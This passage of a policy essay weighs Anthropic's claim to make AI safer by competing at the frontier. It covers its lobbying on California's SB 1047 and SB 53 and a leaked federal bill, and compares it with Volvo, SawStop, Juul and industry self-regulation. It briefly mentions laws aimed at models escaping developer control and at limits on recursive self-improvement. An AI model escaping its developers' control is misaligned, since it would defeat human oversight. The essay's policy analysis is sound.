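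His list is evidence about motive, and a little probability theory shows how much. An observer should multiply the odds that a company cares about safety by this ratio:

P(action, if it cares about safety) / P(action, if it cares only about profit)

Suppose that before the Mythos delay, someone thought the company was equally likely to care about safety or to be interested only in profit. They estimate that a company that cares about safety would have delayed with probability 0.8, and that one interested only in profit would have done so with probability 0.4, because of a chip shortage, publicity or legal advice. The ratio is 2, so the odds that the company cares about safety rise to two to one, or 67%. If a company interested only in profit would never have delayed, the delay would have proved that this one cares about safety.

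The nine decisions would raise the odds to 512 to one if each doubled them independently, but a single commercial strategy could explain several of them. A company that sells to banks and hospitals gains from looking like the responsible choice, and strict safeguards, long risk reports and support for regulation all help it look that way. If this strategy explained all nine decisions, they would count as one observation and the odds would be two to one. The actual odds are somewhere between these figures. Turning away Chinese-controlled customers and defying the Pentagon deserve more weight than the other decisions because they directly lost Anthropic business and so fit the strategy less well.

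Even knowing a developer's motives for certain would not show whether its participation makes the outcome safer. In the worked example at the start, the most careful developer still raised the total risk because its arrival made everyone hurry. The size of a developer's sacrifice is also a poor guide to how much good it does. Giving away 5% of a very valuable company is an enormous sacrifice, but it makes AI safer only if the fund spends the money on safety. Correcting a badly argued risk report after METR's review requires almost no sacrifice and may do more good.

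The lists don't cancel out, because Amodei's is mostly about what kind of company Anthropic is, while Calvin's four items on speed are about its effect on the race. Calling the chips and computing deals ordinary business is a fair defence of the company's motives, but developers accelerate the field through ordinary business.

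## Influence on AI legislation

A law binds every developer, including those that would never copy a careful rival. If working at the frontier helps Anthropic obtain better laws, that could make up for a good deal of acceleration in AI development. Amodei's main example is SB 53, California's 2025 law on catastrophic risks from frontier AI. Amodei wrote, in the reply to Calvin that Mowshowitz reproduces, that Anthropic "played a key role" in the law and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

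Influence on a bill is easier to trace than influence on a rival, because legislatures publish drafts and votes, and companies put their requests in letters. There are three steps:

1. Match what the company asked for to the text legislators later adopted. A match means more if few others asked for the same thing.
2. Compare the date of the company's support with the dates of the drafts and votes.
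3. Ask whether the bill would have become law without that support.

A company can also have a great deal of influence and use it to make a bill weaker.

### SB 1047

SB 53 had a stricter predecessor, SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. It covered models that cost at least $100 million to train. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, developers would have had to plan for safety before training and submit to outside audits, and a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would have overseen them.

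Anthropic's main rivals opposed the bill. Meta complained of "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Google said the bill would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI, Local News Matters reported. Both companies wanted rules aimed at people who misuse AI instead of at developers, according to ABC News' *California considers unique safety regulations for AI companies*. OpenAI (2024) argued that only the federal government should regulate frontier models, and did not request any specific amendments. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision, as quoted in Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

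Anthropic (2024) instead bargained, declining in a letter of 23 July to support the bill as it stood but promising to do so if legislators made all its changes. It wanted developers to publish safety plans whose content the state would not dictate. Under its proposal, the state could act before any harm occurred only if a company had no plan, failed to follow its plan or lied about it, or if a catastrophe was imminent. After a catastrophe, a poor plan would count against the developer in court.

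Wiener amended the bill on 15 August. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the new text, as described by Anthropic and by Calvin in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. At the time, Calvin worked for a group backing the bill.

| Anthropic's request | The August text |
|---|---|
| Make the quality of a safety plan relevant to whether a developer took reasonable care | Adopted |
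| Drop rules on uniform pricing | Adopted |
| Drop references to perjury | Adopted |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished, but three of its duties moved to an existing agency |
| Restrict enforcement before harm occurs | Fines only for actual harm or imminent risk; the attorney general could still seek court orders |
| Narrow whistleblower protections | Lighter duties concerning contractors; Anthropic still thought the protections too broad |
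| Drop identity checks on cloud-computing customers | Not adopted |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents instead of 72 hours | Not adopted |

Some of these matches are weak evidence of Anthropic's influence. For example, Calvin attributes the end of the pricing rules to complaints from start-ups and larger companies. The clause on the quality of safety plans is stronger evidence, because Anthropic had proposed it three weeks earlier and called it the core of its framework. The amendments also included binding rules for auditors, which Anthropic had not requested and later worried about.

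Most of the changes Anthropic obtained removed duties or powers from the bill. They might still have improved it. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked and that the state might enforce the wrong ones. The letters can show that the bill moved towards Anthropic's position, but not whether the changes made it a better law.

On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain of this. A week later the Assembly passed the bill 49 to 15 and the Senate passed it 29 to 9, according to two releases from Senator Wiener's office (*Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*). The Senate had passed an earlier version 32 to 1 (Pluribus News, *AI ‘doomsday’ bill survives crucial Calif. test*), so the bill lost support there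 even as it became milder. Newsom then vetoed it. The legislature would probably have passed the bill without Anthropic's lukewarm letter, which did not persuade the governor.

### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a working group of academics and other experts for advice. Wiener based SB 53 largely on the group's report. The law requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report on the risks of new models, tell the state about critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. Developers that break their published commitments face fines.

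SB 53 is close to what Anthropic wanted in 2024, and it includes the 15-day deadline that Anthropic failed to get into SB 1047. However, it is weaker than Anthropic's earlier proposal in leaving out the rule on liability after a catastrophe. The working group also recommended disclosure over detailed technical rules, so the similarities may reflect its influence rather than Anthropic's. Senator Scott Wiener's office presents the bill as codifying voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

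OpenAI may have had some influence too. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had signed Europe's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law has a much narrower provision that lets the state accept an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents. Google and Meta mostly left the public argument to industry associations, which opposed the bill. After Newsom signed the bill, Meta called it a positive step.

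Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, five days before the legislature's final vote and three weeks before Governor Newsom signed the bill. The Senate had already voted 37–0 for an earlier text, but that text lacked the main disclosure duties (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). An endorsement this late could have reassured wavering legislators or the governor, but it could hardly have shaped the bill. If Anthropic played a key role in the drafting, it did so privately.

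SB 53 would probably have become law without Anthropic's support, because it followed advice commissioned by Governor Newsom, who had vetoed an earlier AI safety bill in 2024. Still, as a company subject to the law, Anthropic could say that it was able to comply, which the bill's nonprofit sponsors could not do.

The public evidence that Anthropic wanted a stronger law is thin. In its endorsement, Anthropic suggested covering models that the computing threshold might miss, requiring more detail about tests, and letting regulators update the rules. All three changes would have strengthened the law, but the suggestions came at the end of the process. Legislators had also removed the July text's requirement for independent audits from 2030, and Anthropic did not ask in its endorsement for them to be restored. In June 2025 Amodei had publicly argued that state laws should focus narrowly on transparency.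 A year later he wrote that such measures were "not enough" but had seemed to be all that was possible. That is consistent with his having asked for more in private. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing what it sent Wiener's office before September.

The claim that supporting SB 53 was politically risky has better evidence. A draft executive order leaked that November, reproduced in *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*, attacked the law and blamed "a fear-based regulatory capture strategy" for such legislation. The White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, had accused Anthropic of much the same thing a month earlier. Complying with the law was less of a burden, since Anthropic said it would formalise practices that it and several rivals already followed.

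### Company policies as templates for law

New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice turned the voluntary safety framework into something closer to a legal duty. The New York law, sponsored by Alex Bores, requires large developers to write and publish a framework. The European code, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter commits developers of the most capable models to adopt and follow a framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

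A company can influence legislation this way without wanting to. In June 2025 the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark warned that RAISE's fines threatened smaller companies. Bores replied that the bill covered only developers spending more than $100 million on computing power. New York's governor signed a version closer to SB 53 that December, and Anthropic welcomed it. One critic, citing unnamed sources, says Anthropic's representatives also argued privately against compulsory frameworks in Europe. Even if that is true, Anthropic's framework was among those that gave legislators a model.

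Holding companies to their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. A possible example is the second, weaker framework that Calvin criticised, which Anthropic wrote after SB 53 passed.

### The leaked federal bill

In June 2026 Anthropic urged Congress not to block state AI laws without a "rigorous" federal law to replace them, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*. On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade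 a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to rewrite part of its leaked AI bill after safety backlash* (2026).

Critics compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that evaluators under Anthropic's bill could certify themselves and that the court would not have to defer to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. The court would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer and users, but Calvin pointed out that the draft did not require it to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

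Both bills would override SB 53, RAISE and a similar Illinois law, so Anthropic was not alone in wanting pre-emption. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, had already judged the Obernolte–Trahan proposal the best federal framework so far but harmful on balance as written, because it displaced so much state law. Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk, though Hashim credits it with better provisions on security, escaped models and automated AI research.

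The draft is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's earlier positions. In 2024 the company called for "very adaptable regulation", and in 2025 it wanted regulators to be able to update the rules. But under its draft, Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, explains this by saying that Anthropic fears government enforcement against itself more than it fears a government too weak to enforce rules on everyone. That fear is understandable after Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon, but it is a reason to discount the company's advice on how much power the government should have.

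Anthropic first defended the draft as "sensible policies" it had promoted since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, then conceded that the language on pre-emption was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. On 7 December Amodei said that congressional offices had asked for the text, that his team had gone beyond its task and that he had not read the document, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). If so, the draft is weaker evidence of what Amodei wants, and a chief executive's essays may not show what the company lobbies for.

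### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's November essay set out what he thinks a federal law should contain. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes the principles:

1. Developers assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test every frontier model. The government can block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
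3. Every frontier developer gives embedded evaluators roughly the access of an employee.
4. A "speed limit" prevents full recursive self-improvement, perhaps by making developers wait before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Licensed testers and a broader power to block models address two of the main complaints about the October draft. Critics therefore seem to have changed Anthropic's public position within six weeks, although Amodei had already called for mandatory testing in June. The principles would restrict Anthropic more than most developers while it is among the leading developers. Anthropic has begun applying a version of the speed limit to itself by waiting 14 days before it lets a new model do research on improving later ones.

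But a company risks little by asking for a strict law that is unlikely to pass. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation that the new Democratic Congress enacts. The terms Anthropic's lobbyists accept when a weaker bill has a real chance of passing will be more informative.

### Election money

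Developers and their leaders also spent money on the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a campaign group that favours light national rules over separate state laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. Its first target was Bores, who was running for Congress. Meta committed about $65 million to groups supporting state candidates friendly to the AI industry.

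On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Anthropic thereby funded opposition to a campaign backed by other AI companies' leaders and investors. Both sides' figures are opening commitments made more than eight months before the vote, not final spending totals. Public First Action also opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed stronger protections, a condition that critics say Anthropic's own draft bill did not meet.

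### How much of the influence claim the documents support

Anthropic's best-documented influence is on SB 1047, where its requests mostly loosened the bill. It also publicly supported SB 53 when no other frontier developer had endorsed it. The main evidence that it played a "key role" in that law, and that it wanted a stronger one, is Amodei's word. The allegations that it privately lobbied against regulation are no better supported, since they come from critics and unnamed sources.

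The documents also don't establish that Anthropic needed to be at the frontier to influence the legislation. Nonprofits that train no models sponsored both California bills and got one of them enacted. A governor worried about driving companies away probably gives extra weight to a developer's assurance that it can operate under a law, but any company covered by the law could give that assurance, whether or not it had the best model.

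## Safety-focused companies in other markets: cars, table saws and e-cigarettes

Anthropic's record of influencing rivals and laws covers only a few years, and some of the best evidence for it is private. Companies in older markets have made similar claims for long enough that outsiders can see what followed. Volvo let other carmakers use its seat belt design for free, SawStop built a table saw whose blade stops when it touches skin, and Juul sold e-cigarettes as a way to quit smoking.

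These markets differ greatly from AI. Cars, saws and cigarettes mostly harm the people who use them, and researchers can count the harm as it occurs, using hospital records and surveys. The catastrophes that AI developers warn about would also harm people who never used their products. They might happen only once, in which case nobody could wait for injury figures before correcting a mistake.

### Volvo gives away the seat belt

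Nils Bohlin designed ejection seats for Saab's aircraft before Volvo hired him as a safety engineer in 1958, according to Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin*. A year later he had designed a belt with one strap across the lap and another across the chest. The straps form a V pointing at a low anchor beside the seat, which keeps the belt in position in a crash. According to a Volvo press release copied by the Volvo Owners Club, Volvo fitted the belt as standard to two models in the Nordic countries and let anyone use the patent for free.

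Car seat belts already existed, and two Americans, Roger Griswold and Hugh DeHaven, had patented a three-point design in 1955. Volvo developed a more practical version and put it in ordinary cars without waiting for a law to require it.

Volvo's three-point belt took much longer to reach virtually every car worldwide than the "very soon" claimed in Volvo Cars' *Debunking 7 myths around safety belts*. University Volvo's *Automotive History 101*, a dealer's page, dates the American requirement to 1968, nine years after Volvo introduced the belt. Even then, the federal rule allowed separate lap and shoulder straps in the front and lap belts alone in the back. Germany allowed lap belts on rear seats until July 2004, according to the German patent office's history *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*.

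Volvo also gave regulators evidence from real crashes. In 1967 Bohlin published a study of 28,000 accidents involving Volvos in Sweden. It found no deaths among belted occupants at speeds below 60 miles per hour, while unbelted occupants died at much lower speeds. The company was studying its own product, but this evidence could not have existed until somebody sold cars with the belts.

Most people still didn't wear them. Official surveys in three countries show what changed that:

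| Country | Change in the law | Belt use before | Belt use after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain (front seats) | Wearing compulsory from January 1983 | About 40% | Over 90% |
| West Germany (front seats) | Fines from August 1984 | About 60% | Over 90% |
| United States | First state law in 1984, most others by 1990 | 14% | 49% in 1990, 91% in 2024 |

West Germany required people to wear seat belts from 1976 but did not fine anyone for ignoring the rule until 1984. When New York passed the first state law requiring belt use, every new car in the United States had come with belts for about sixteen years, but only one person in seven wore them. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) compares states that passed laws at different times. It estimates that a law raised belt use by about 11 percentage points if the police could enforce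 it only after stopping a driver for something else, and by about 22 points if they could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt.

At most 14 percentage points of American seat belt use came from carmakers' example, rules requiring cars to have belts, and drivers' own good sense. Laws requiring people to wear belts account for much of the rest, along with publicity and changing habits. These causes can't be fully separated, because laws on wearing belts only work in cars that have them.

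This makes Volvo's estimate of its own effect hard to accept. The dealer's page reports an estimate by Volvo that the seat belt had saved more than a million lives by 2002. Volvo Cars' *A heritage of safety innovations* gives a similar figure, but for lives saved "as a result of Volvo Cars waiving its patent rights". That would be right only if, without the waiver, no other carmaker would ever have paid for a licence, designed a different belt or waited for the patent to expire. A fairer estimate would count only the lives saved because Volvo made good belts available sooner. Nobody seems to have calculated that number, which must be much smaller but could still be very large.

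The seat belt spread because it was a cheap, finished part that any rival could copy. An inspector could see whether a car had one, and a government could require it. AI safety research has some of these traits. The method of training models on human preferences, which OpenAI and DeepMind researchers published in 2017, spread across the industry in much the same way. But no developer has a method that reliably makes very powerful AI safe, so none has anything as complete as the seat belt to give away.

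Volvo was also a small carmaker in 1959, and its seat belt design became the world's standard even though Volvo sold neither the most cars nor the fastest. This counts against Anthropic's remark that "you can't do safety from second place", at least for safety measures that others can copy from a published description.

### SawStop and the saw that stops

A table saw has a circular blade that sticks up through a flat table, and the user pushes wood into it by hand. In 1999 Stephen Gass, a patent attorney with a doctorate, invented a brake for it. The saw puts a small electrical signal on the blade, and a finger that touches the blade absorbs part of the signal. The drop triggers a brake that stops the blade and pulls it under the table in less than five milliseconds (Israel, Baumann and Baxter, 2016, *Revised Final Table Saws Market Research Report*), so the user usually gets only a nick.

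Gass offered the brake to the big manufacturers, including Ryobi in 2000. He told NPR that they said "safety doesn't sell" (LAist's *Sharp edge one mans quest to improve saw safety*). In 2003 he and his colleagues petitioned the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to require such a system on every saw. Their company began selling its own saws in 2004.

#### Why rivals declined

*Table saw technology aims to save fingers* (Arnold, 2004) reports several reasons the manufacturers gave. They called the brake unproven, said retooling would cost tens of millions of dollars, and worried that adding the brake to only some models would expose them to lawsuits over the saws without it.

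The brake itself was fairly cheap. The regulator's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (Federal Register, 2023) puts the extra parts and labour at about $58 for a SawStop saw in 2012. But a light saw needs redesigning to withstand the shock of the brake, and the Power Tool Institute, the rivals' trade group, estimated the full cost at $100 to $800 a saw. Small bench saws, which start at about $129, make up roughly 79% of sales. The regulator expected the price of the cheapest to rise to $400 or more. SawStop's own cheapest model cost $900.

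Gass also wanted a royalty of 8% of the wholesale price, according to *Table Saw Safety* (2011), the CPSC's log of a meeting with him. On a saw with a $300 wholesale price, that would be $24, much less than the trade group's estimate of the redesign cost. Rivals at the meeting objected more to other terms, such as a demand that they convert all their saws to his system.

The fear of lawsuits proved reasonable. In 2005, Carlos Osorio, a floor installer, badly injured his hand on a $179 Ryobi saw. Gass testified for him, and a jury awarded $1.5 million, although it found Osorio 35% at fault. In *Osorio v. One World Technologies, Inc.*, the appeals court upheld the verdict. Judge Torruella (2011) wrote that the jury could consider the extra cost and weight of a safer saw but did not have to treat them as decisive.

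Osorio alleged that the manufacturers shared an understanding that if one adopted the brake, the rest would face greater liability for not doing so. SawStop made the same allegation in its own lawsuit. In 2015 an appeals court found its claim of a group boycott plausible enough to proceed (Justia's *SD3, LLC v. Black & Decker* (2015)), but in 2018 the court ruled that SawStop had sued too late (Justia's *SD3 II, LLC v. Black & Decker* (2018)). No court has decided whether a boycott took place.

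The Osorio case suggests that a careful company can also influence its rivals through lawsuits, which Amodei's account of hiring and reputation leaves out. Once one company sells a safer product, a person injured by a rival's product can use it to show a jury that the danger was avoidable. A careful AI developer could have the same effect on its rivals, but only if the harm leaves someone alive to sue and can be traced to one model.

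#### SawStop's share of the market and the injury figures

There is no published figure for SawStop's overall market share. Members of the Power Tool Institute sell about 80% of table saws in the United States. SawStop told Israel and colleagues that it led the market for cast-iron saws, which they took to mean the two larger types, contractor and cabinet saws. Those types make up only about a fifth of unit sales. Woodworker's Journal's *SawStop Reaches 50,000-Shipped Milestone* quotes the company calling its product "the reference saw in cabinet shops". But Americans were buying about 600,000 table saws a year in the early 2010s, so the 50,000 saws SawStop had shipped equaled about one month's sales for the whole market.

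The number of injuries hardly changed. The regulator estimates that emergency departments treated 30,100 people for table saw blade injuries in 2010 and 30,000 in 2021. Its estimate for amputations went from 3,500 to 3,400. Neither series shows a statistically significant trend.

The brake seems to work, but it was on too few saws to noticeably change the national injury total. SawStop supplied data on more than 7,000 activations, none of which ended in a severe injury, and the regulator assumed that the technology would remove 90% of the social cost of these accidents. If 5% of saws had the brake and it prevented 90% of the injuries on them, the total would fall by 4.5%, or about 1,350 a year, while the uncertainty in the 2021 estimate is nearly 6,000 in either direction.

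SawStop may have influenced other makers' blade guards. When the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) gave SawStop an award in 2001, CPSC staff asked the body that writes the industry's voluntary standard to revise it, because the agency now considered SawStop's brake feasible. The 2007 revision required a new type of guard that users can remove while leaving in place the part that stops wood from being thrown back at them. Every new saw was supposed to have the new guard by 2010.

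It is unclear whether the new guards helped. Pollitzer and Kim (2019), in *Table Saw Update 2019*, circulated a staff study in which the estimated risk of injury in 2017 was about seven times higher on saws with the old guards. But total injuries did not fall as the new guards became more common, and the staff could not explain the conflict. People who bought newer saws may have been more careful, and many users take the guards off. Proposals to add a brake requirement to the voluntary standard failed in 2015 and 2016.

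#### The case against Bosch

One large rival, Bosch, did follow in March 2015, when it announced the REAXX, a portable saw that also detected skin but used a small explosive charge to drive the blade below the table. When the regulator's staff pushed an artificial finger into both companies' saws, the cuts were 1.5 to 2.8 millimetres deep on SawStop's and 1.8 to 2.5 on Bosch's. Bosch's saw was cheaper to reset because its $100 cartridge worked twice and the blade survived, whereas each SawStop activation used up a $95 cartridge and a blade.

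SawStop filed a patent complaint that July, and in January 2017 the US International Trade Commission barred Bosch from importing or selling the saw. The two companies settled in 2018, but Bosch did not bring the saw back. The terms of the settlement are secret (Feldman, 2023, *COPF Letter to TTS and SawStop*). Feldman was one of the regulator's commissioners, and TTS is the German company that bought SawStop in 2017.

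A competitor had adopted SawStop's safety practice at its own expense, as a race to the top predicts, and SawStop went to court to stop it. SawStop had a legal right to do so. Gass had spent years developing the brake after everyone else turned it down, and he might not have found the money without patents to protect it. But by 2017 those patents were keeping an equally effective brake off the market.

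Other manufacturers found it hard to license SawStop's technology. By 2016, Israel and colleagues knew of only one licence, for an Italian maker of large sliding saws. *Companies Allege SawStop Refused to License Safety Tech* (Stuart, 2024) concludes that companies' comments to the regulator strongly support the allegation.

#### The federal rule

The regulator granted Gass's petition in 2006, lost its quorum days later, and did not formally begin work on a rule until 2011. It proposed one in 2017 and a revised version in 2023. Under the revised rule, a saw could cut no more than 3.5 millimetres into an artificial finger moving towards the blade at one metre per second. Manufacturers could use any technology that passed. The regulator estimated the net benefit at $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year, even though higher prices would cut sales by 17% to 50%.

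Susan Orenga of the Power Tool Institute objected that no manufacturer should petition for a mandate that serves its own interest and would give it a monopoly. Gass answered that whether he was greedy didn't matter, because the question was whether society would be better off (Fountain and Arnold (2024), in *'Planet Money': What does it take to make table saws safer?*). He was right about how to judge the rule, but his company's patents still affected how much it would cost everybody else.

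On 28 February 2024, almost 21 years after the petition, SawStop (2024) promised to give one patent to the public on the day the rule took effect. It said opponents had called this patent their main obstacle. Its chief executive told the regulator, "We are not a gatekeeper." That May, SawStop sued Felder over three other patents. The regulator had cited Felder's saw as a possible alternative. Feldman and Dziak (2024) replied in *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak* that SawStop was "very much a gatekeeper" and noted that it owned more than 100 patents. The Power Tool Institute adds in *Facts About CPSC’s Proposed Table Saw Rule* that some of these patents seem to cover almost any fast-reacting brake.

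Feldman was running the agency by August 2025, when it announced that it would drop the rule. Morrison Foerster's *CPSC Declares a Regulatory “Turning Point”* quotes him as saying that the agency would no longer pursue rules that impose unnecessary costs or reduce competition. In September the Federal Trade Commission also called for the rule's withdrawal on competition grounds (Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for ‘undermining table saw safety standards’*). The CPSC formally withdrew the rule on 29 September (Federal Register, 2025).

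The patents were probably not the only reason the table saw rule was dropped. The same notice dropped proposals on off-road vehicles and aerosol dusters, where no company like SawStop was suing anyone, so a government hostile to regulation might have dropped the saw rule even without the patents. But the patents gave opponents their best argument throughout the many years when other administrations might have passed it. In 2011 even Robert Adler, a commissioner who later called the rule's benefits "spectacular", said he opposed giving any company a windfall through regulation.

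The outcome in this case depended on who controlled the safer technology. SawStop showed that its brake worked and protected its customers' fingers, but then used its patents in a way that made it harder for other people to get the same protection. AI developers rarely use patents this way, but they can keep safety methods secret, and a method may be hard to publish without revealing how to build a stronger model. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report raise a similar problem.

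The SawStop dispute also resembles the one over whether Anthropic wants strict laws so that it can capture the market. SawStop would have had a stronger answer if it had published fair licence terms in 2003, when it first asked for the mandate. An AI developer that lobbies for a compulsory safeguard could likewise release, before the law passes, whatever its rivals need to comply.

### Juul and the cigarette

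Juul's founders, James Monsees and Adam Bowen, were smokers who met as graduate students at Stanford. They launched the Juul e-cigarette in June 2015. The company described its mission as improving the lives of the world's one billion adult smokers by eliminating cigarettes, which is a clear example of a displacement claim. Cigarettes kill about half of the people who keep smoking them. E-cigarettes heat a nicotine liquid without burning tobacco and expose users to far fewer toxins.

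Juul used nicotine salts, which made a strong dose easy to inhale. That helped smokers switch, but it also made the product just as easy to inhale for people who had never smoked. Its early advertisements featured young models. By late 2018 Juul had about three-quarters of e-cigarette sales recorded by American retail scanners, and Altria, the maker of Marlboro, bought 35% of the company for $12.8 billion.

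#### Young people

The National Youth Tobacco Survey, which the US government runs in schools every year, asks students what they have used in the past 30 days. These are the results for high school students:

| Year | E-cigarettes | Cigarettes |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 1.5% | 15.8% |
| 2015 | 16.0% | 9.3% |
| 2017 | 11.7% | 7.6% |
| 2018 | 20.8% | 8.1% |
| 2019 | 27.5% | 5.8% |
| 2020 | 19.6% | 4.6% |
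| 2024 | 7.8% | 1.7% |

Teenage vaping had already reached 16% before many people had heard of Juul. But the rate more than doubled between 2017 and 2019, as Juul came to dominate the market. In 2019, about 59% of high school users named Juul as their usual brand.

Some of these teenagers would otherwise have smoked, but the table limits how many. At most 17.3% of students used either product in 2011 (15.8% plus 1.5%, if nobody used both), and at least 27.5% did in 2019. So even if vaping caused the entire fall in smoking, at least ten more students in every hundred were using nicotine in 2019 than in 2011.

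It is harder to establish whether vaping also leads teenagers to smoke. In a 2017 review of studies that followed young people over time, Soneji and colleagues found that those who had tried e-cigarettes had more than three times the odds of later trying cigarettes as those who had not. But teenagers who try one risky thing tend to try others, and statistical adjustments may not fully account for this. Teenage smoking also fell faster as vaping spread, when it should have risen if vaping were a strong cause of smoking.

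#### Adults

The best evidence that e-cigarettes help adults comes from randomised trials, because smokers who choose to vape may be keener to quit than those who don't. *A Randomized Trial of E-Cigarettes versus Nicotine-Replacement Therapy* (Hajek et al., 2019) assigned 886 British smokers either to e-cigarettes or to products such as patches and gum. After a year, 18.0% of the e-cigarette group had stopped smoking, compared with 9.9% of the other group. Of those who quit smoking with e-cigarettes, 80% were still vaping.

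The trial used refillable devices and gave everyone counselling, so it doesn't measure what happened when people bought a Juul at a petrol station. Juul funded a survey of about 18,000 smokers who had bought its starter kit, and about half of those who responded a year later said they no longer smoked. But the survey had no comparison group, and smokers who pay for an alternative are more likely than others to want to quit.

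Economists test whether people substitute cigarettes for e-cigarettes by checking whether taxes on e-cigarettes increase smoking. Saffer and colleagues (2020), in *E-Cigarettes and Adult Smoking*, studied Minnesota, which taxed e-cigarettes at 95% of the wholesale price. They compared it with a weighted mix of other states that had similar smoking trends before the tax. Smoking rose in Minnesota relative to that mix, and the researchers estimated that about 32,400 more adults would have quit without the tax. Later research on taxes found similar substitution among teenagers, so measures that cut youth vaping probably pushed some young people towards cigarettes.

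#### Adding up the benefit and the harm

Two teams estimated the overall effect of e-cigarettes on the population's health and reached opposite conclusions. *Potential deaths averted in USA by replacing cigarettes with e-cigarettes* (Levy et al., 2018) modelled what would happen if vaping largely replaced smoking over ten years. If vaping carried 5% of the excess risk of smoking, Americans would avoid 6.6 million early deaths by 2100. In a pessimistic version, with 40% of the risk and slower switching, they would avoid 1.6 million.

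*Quantifying population-level health benefits and harms of e-cigarette use in the United States* (Soneji and colleagues, 2018) estimates that a single year's e-cigarette use would help 2,070 adults to stop smoking for good but lead 168,000 young people to start and eventually smoke every day, with the loss of about 1.5 million years of life. This result depends heavily on the assumption that vaping causes most of the later smoking among teenagers who vape. The continued fall in youth smoking makes that hard to believe, but Levy and colleagues also assume switching on a scale that had not happened.

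The evidence from trials and taxes supports a modest version of Juul's claim. E-cigarettes help some adults stop smoking, and Juul, as the leading brand, very likely helped many of them. It also sold nicotine to many teenagers who would not otherwise have used it. In July 2025 the Food and Drug Administration authorised Juul's tobacco and menthol products after judging that the benefit to adult smokers outweighed the risk to young people. By then Juul had agreed to pay American states more than $1 billion to settle claims that it had marketed to minors.

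The deciding feature was that Juul earned the same money from a new user as from a smoker who switched. Its mission covered only the smokers, but its growth depended on both groups. Frontier AI developers also earn revenue from both kinds of customer. If a bank moves its work from a careless developer's model to Claude, Anthropic has displaced something worse. But Anthropic also gains revenue when a company that had used no AI starts running thousands of Claude agents, which displaces nothing and pays for the next model. Customer counts and market share combine both kinds of growth.

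After Juul withdrew most of its flavours in 2019 and regulators restricted flavoured cartridges early the next year, many young users moved to cheap disposable e-cigarettes, often from Chinese manufacturers that paid little attention to American rules. By 2024, Elf Bar was the brand teenagers named most often. A careful AI developer that left the market would probably not undo its effect on demand either, because less careful suppliers would serve the customers it had attracted.

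## Industry safety programmes in chemicals and nuclear power

Volvo, SawStop and Juul each tried to change a market on their own. Leading companies can also found an industry body that sets standards for all its members. American nuclear utilities did this in 1979 and American chemical companies in 1989, each after a disaster. The two programmes had very different results, and comparing them helps identify what careful companies need to raise the standards of careless ones.

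### Responsible Care

In 1984 a chemical leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public blamed other chemical companies as well as Union Carbide. Favourable opinion of the American chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, according to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). In industry polls, most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. Canadian companies launched a safety programme called Responsible Care in 1985, and in 1989 the main American trade association adopted it and made it a condition of membership.

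Members agreed to follow six codes, which listed more than 100 management practices but set no specific targets for results. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress. The association could expel members but never had, and one of its board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

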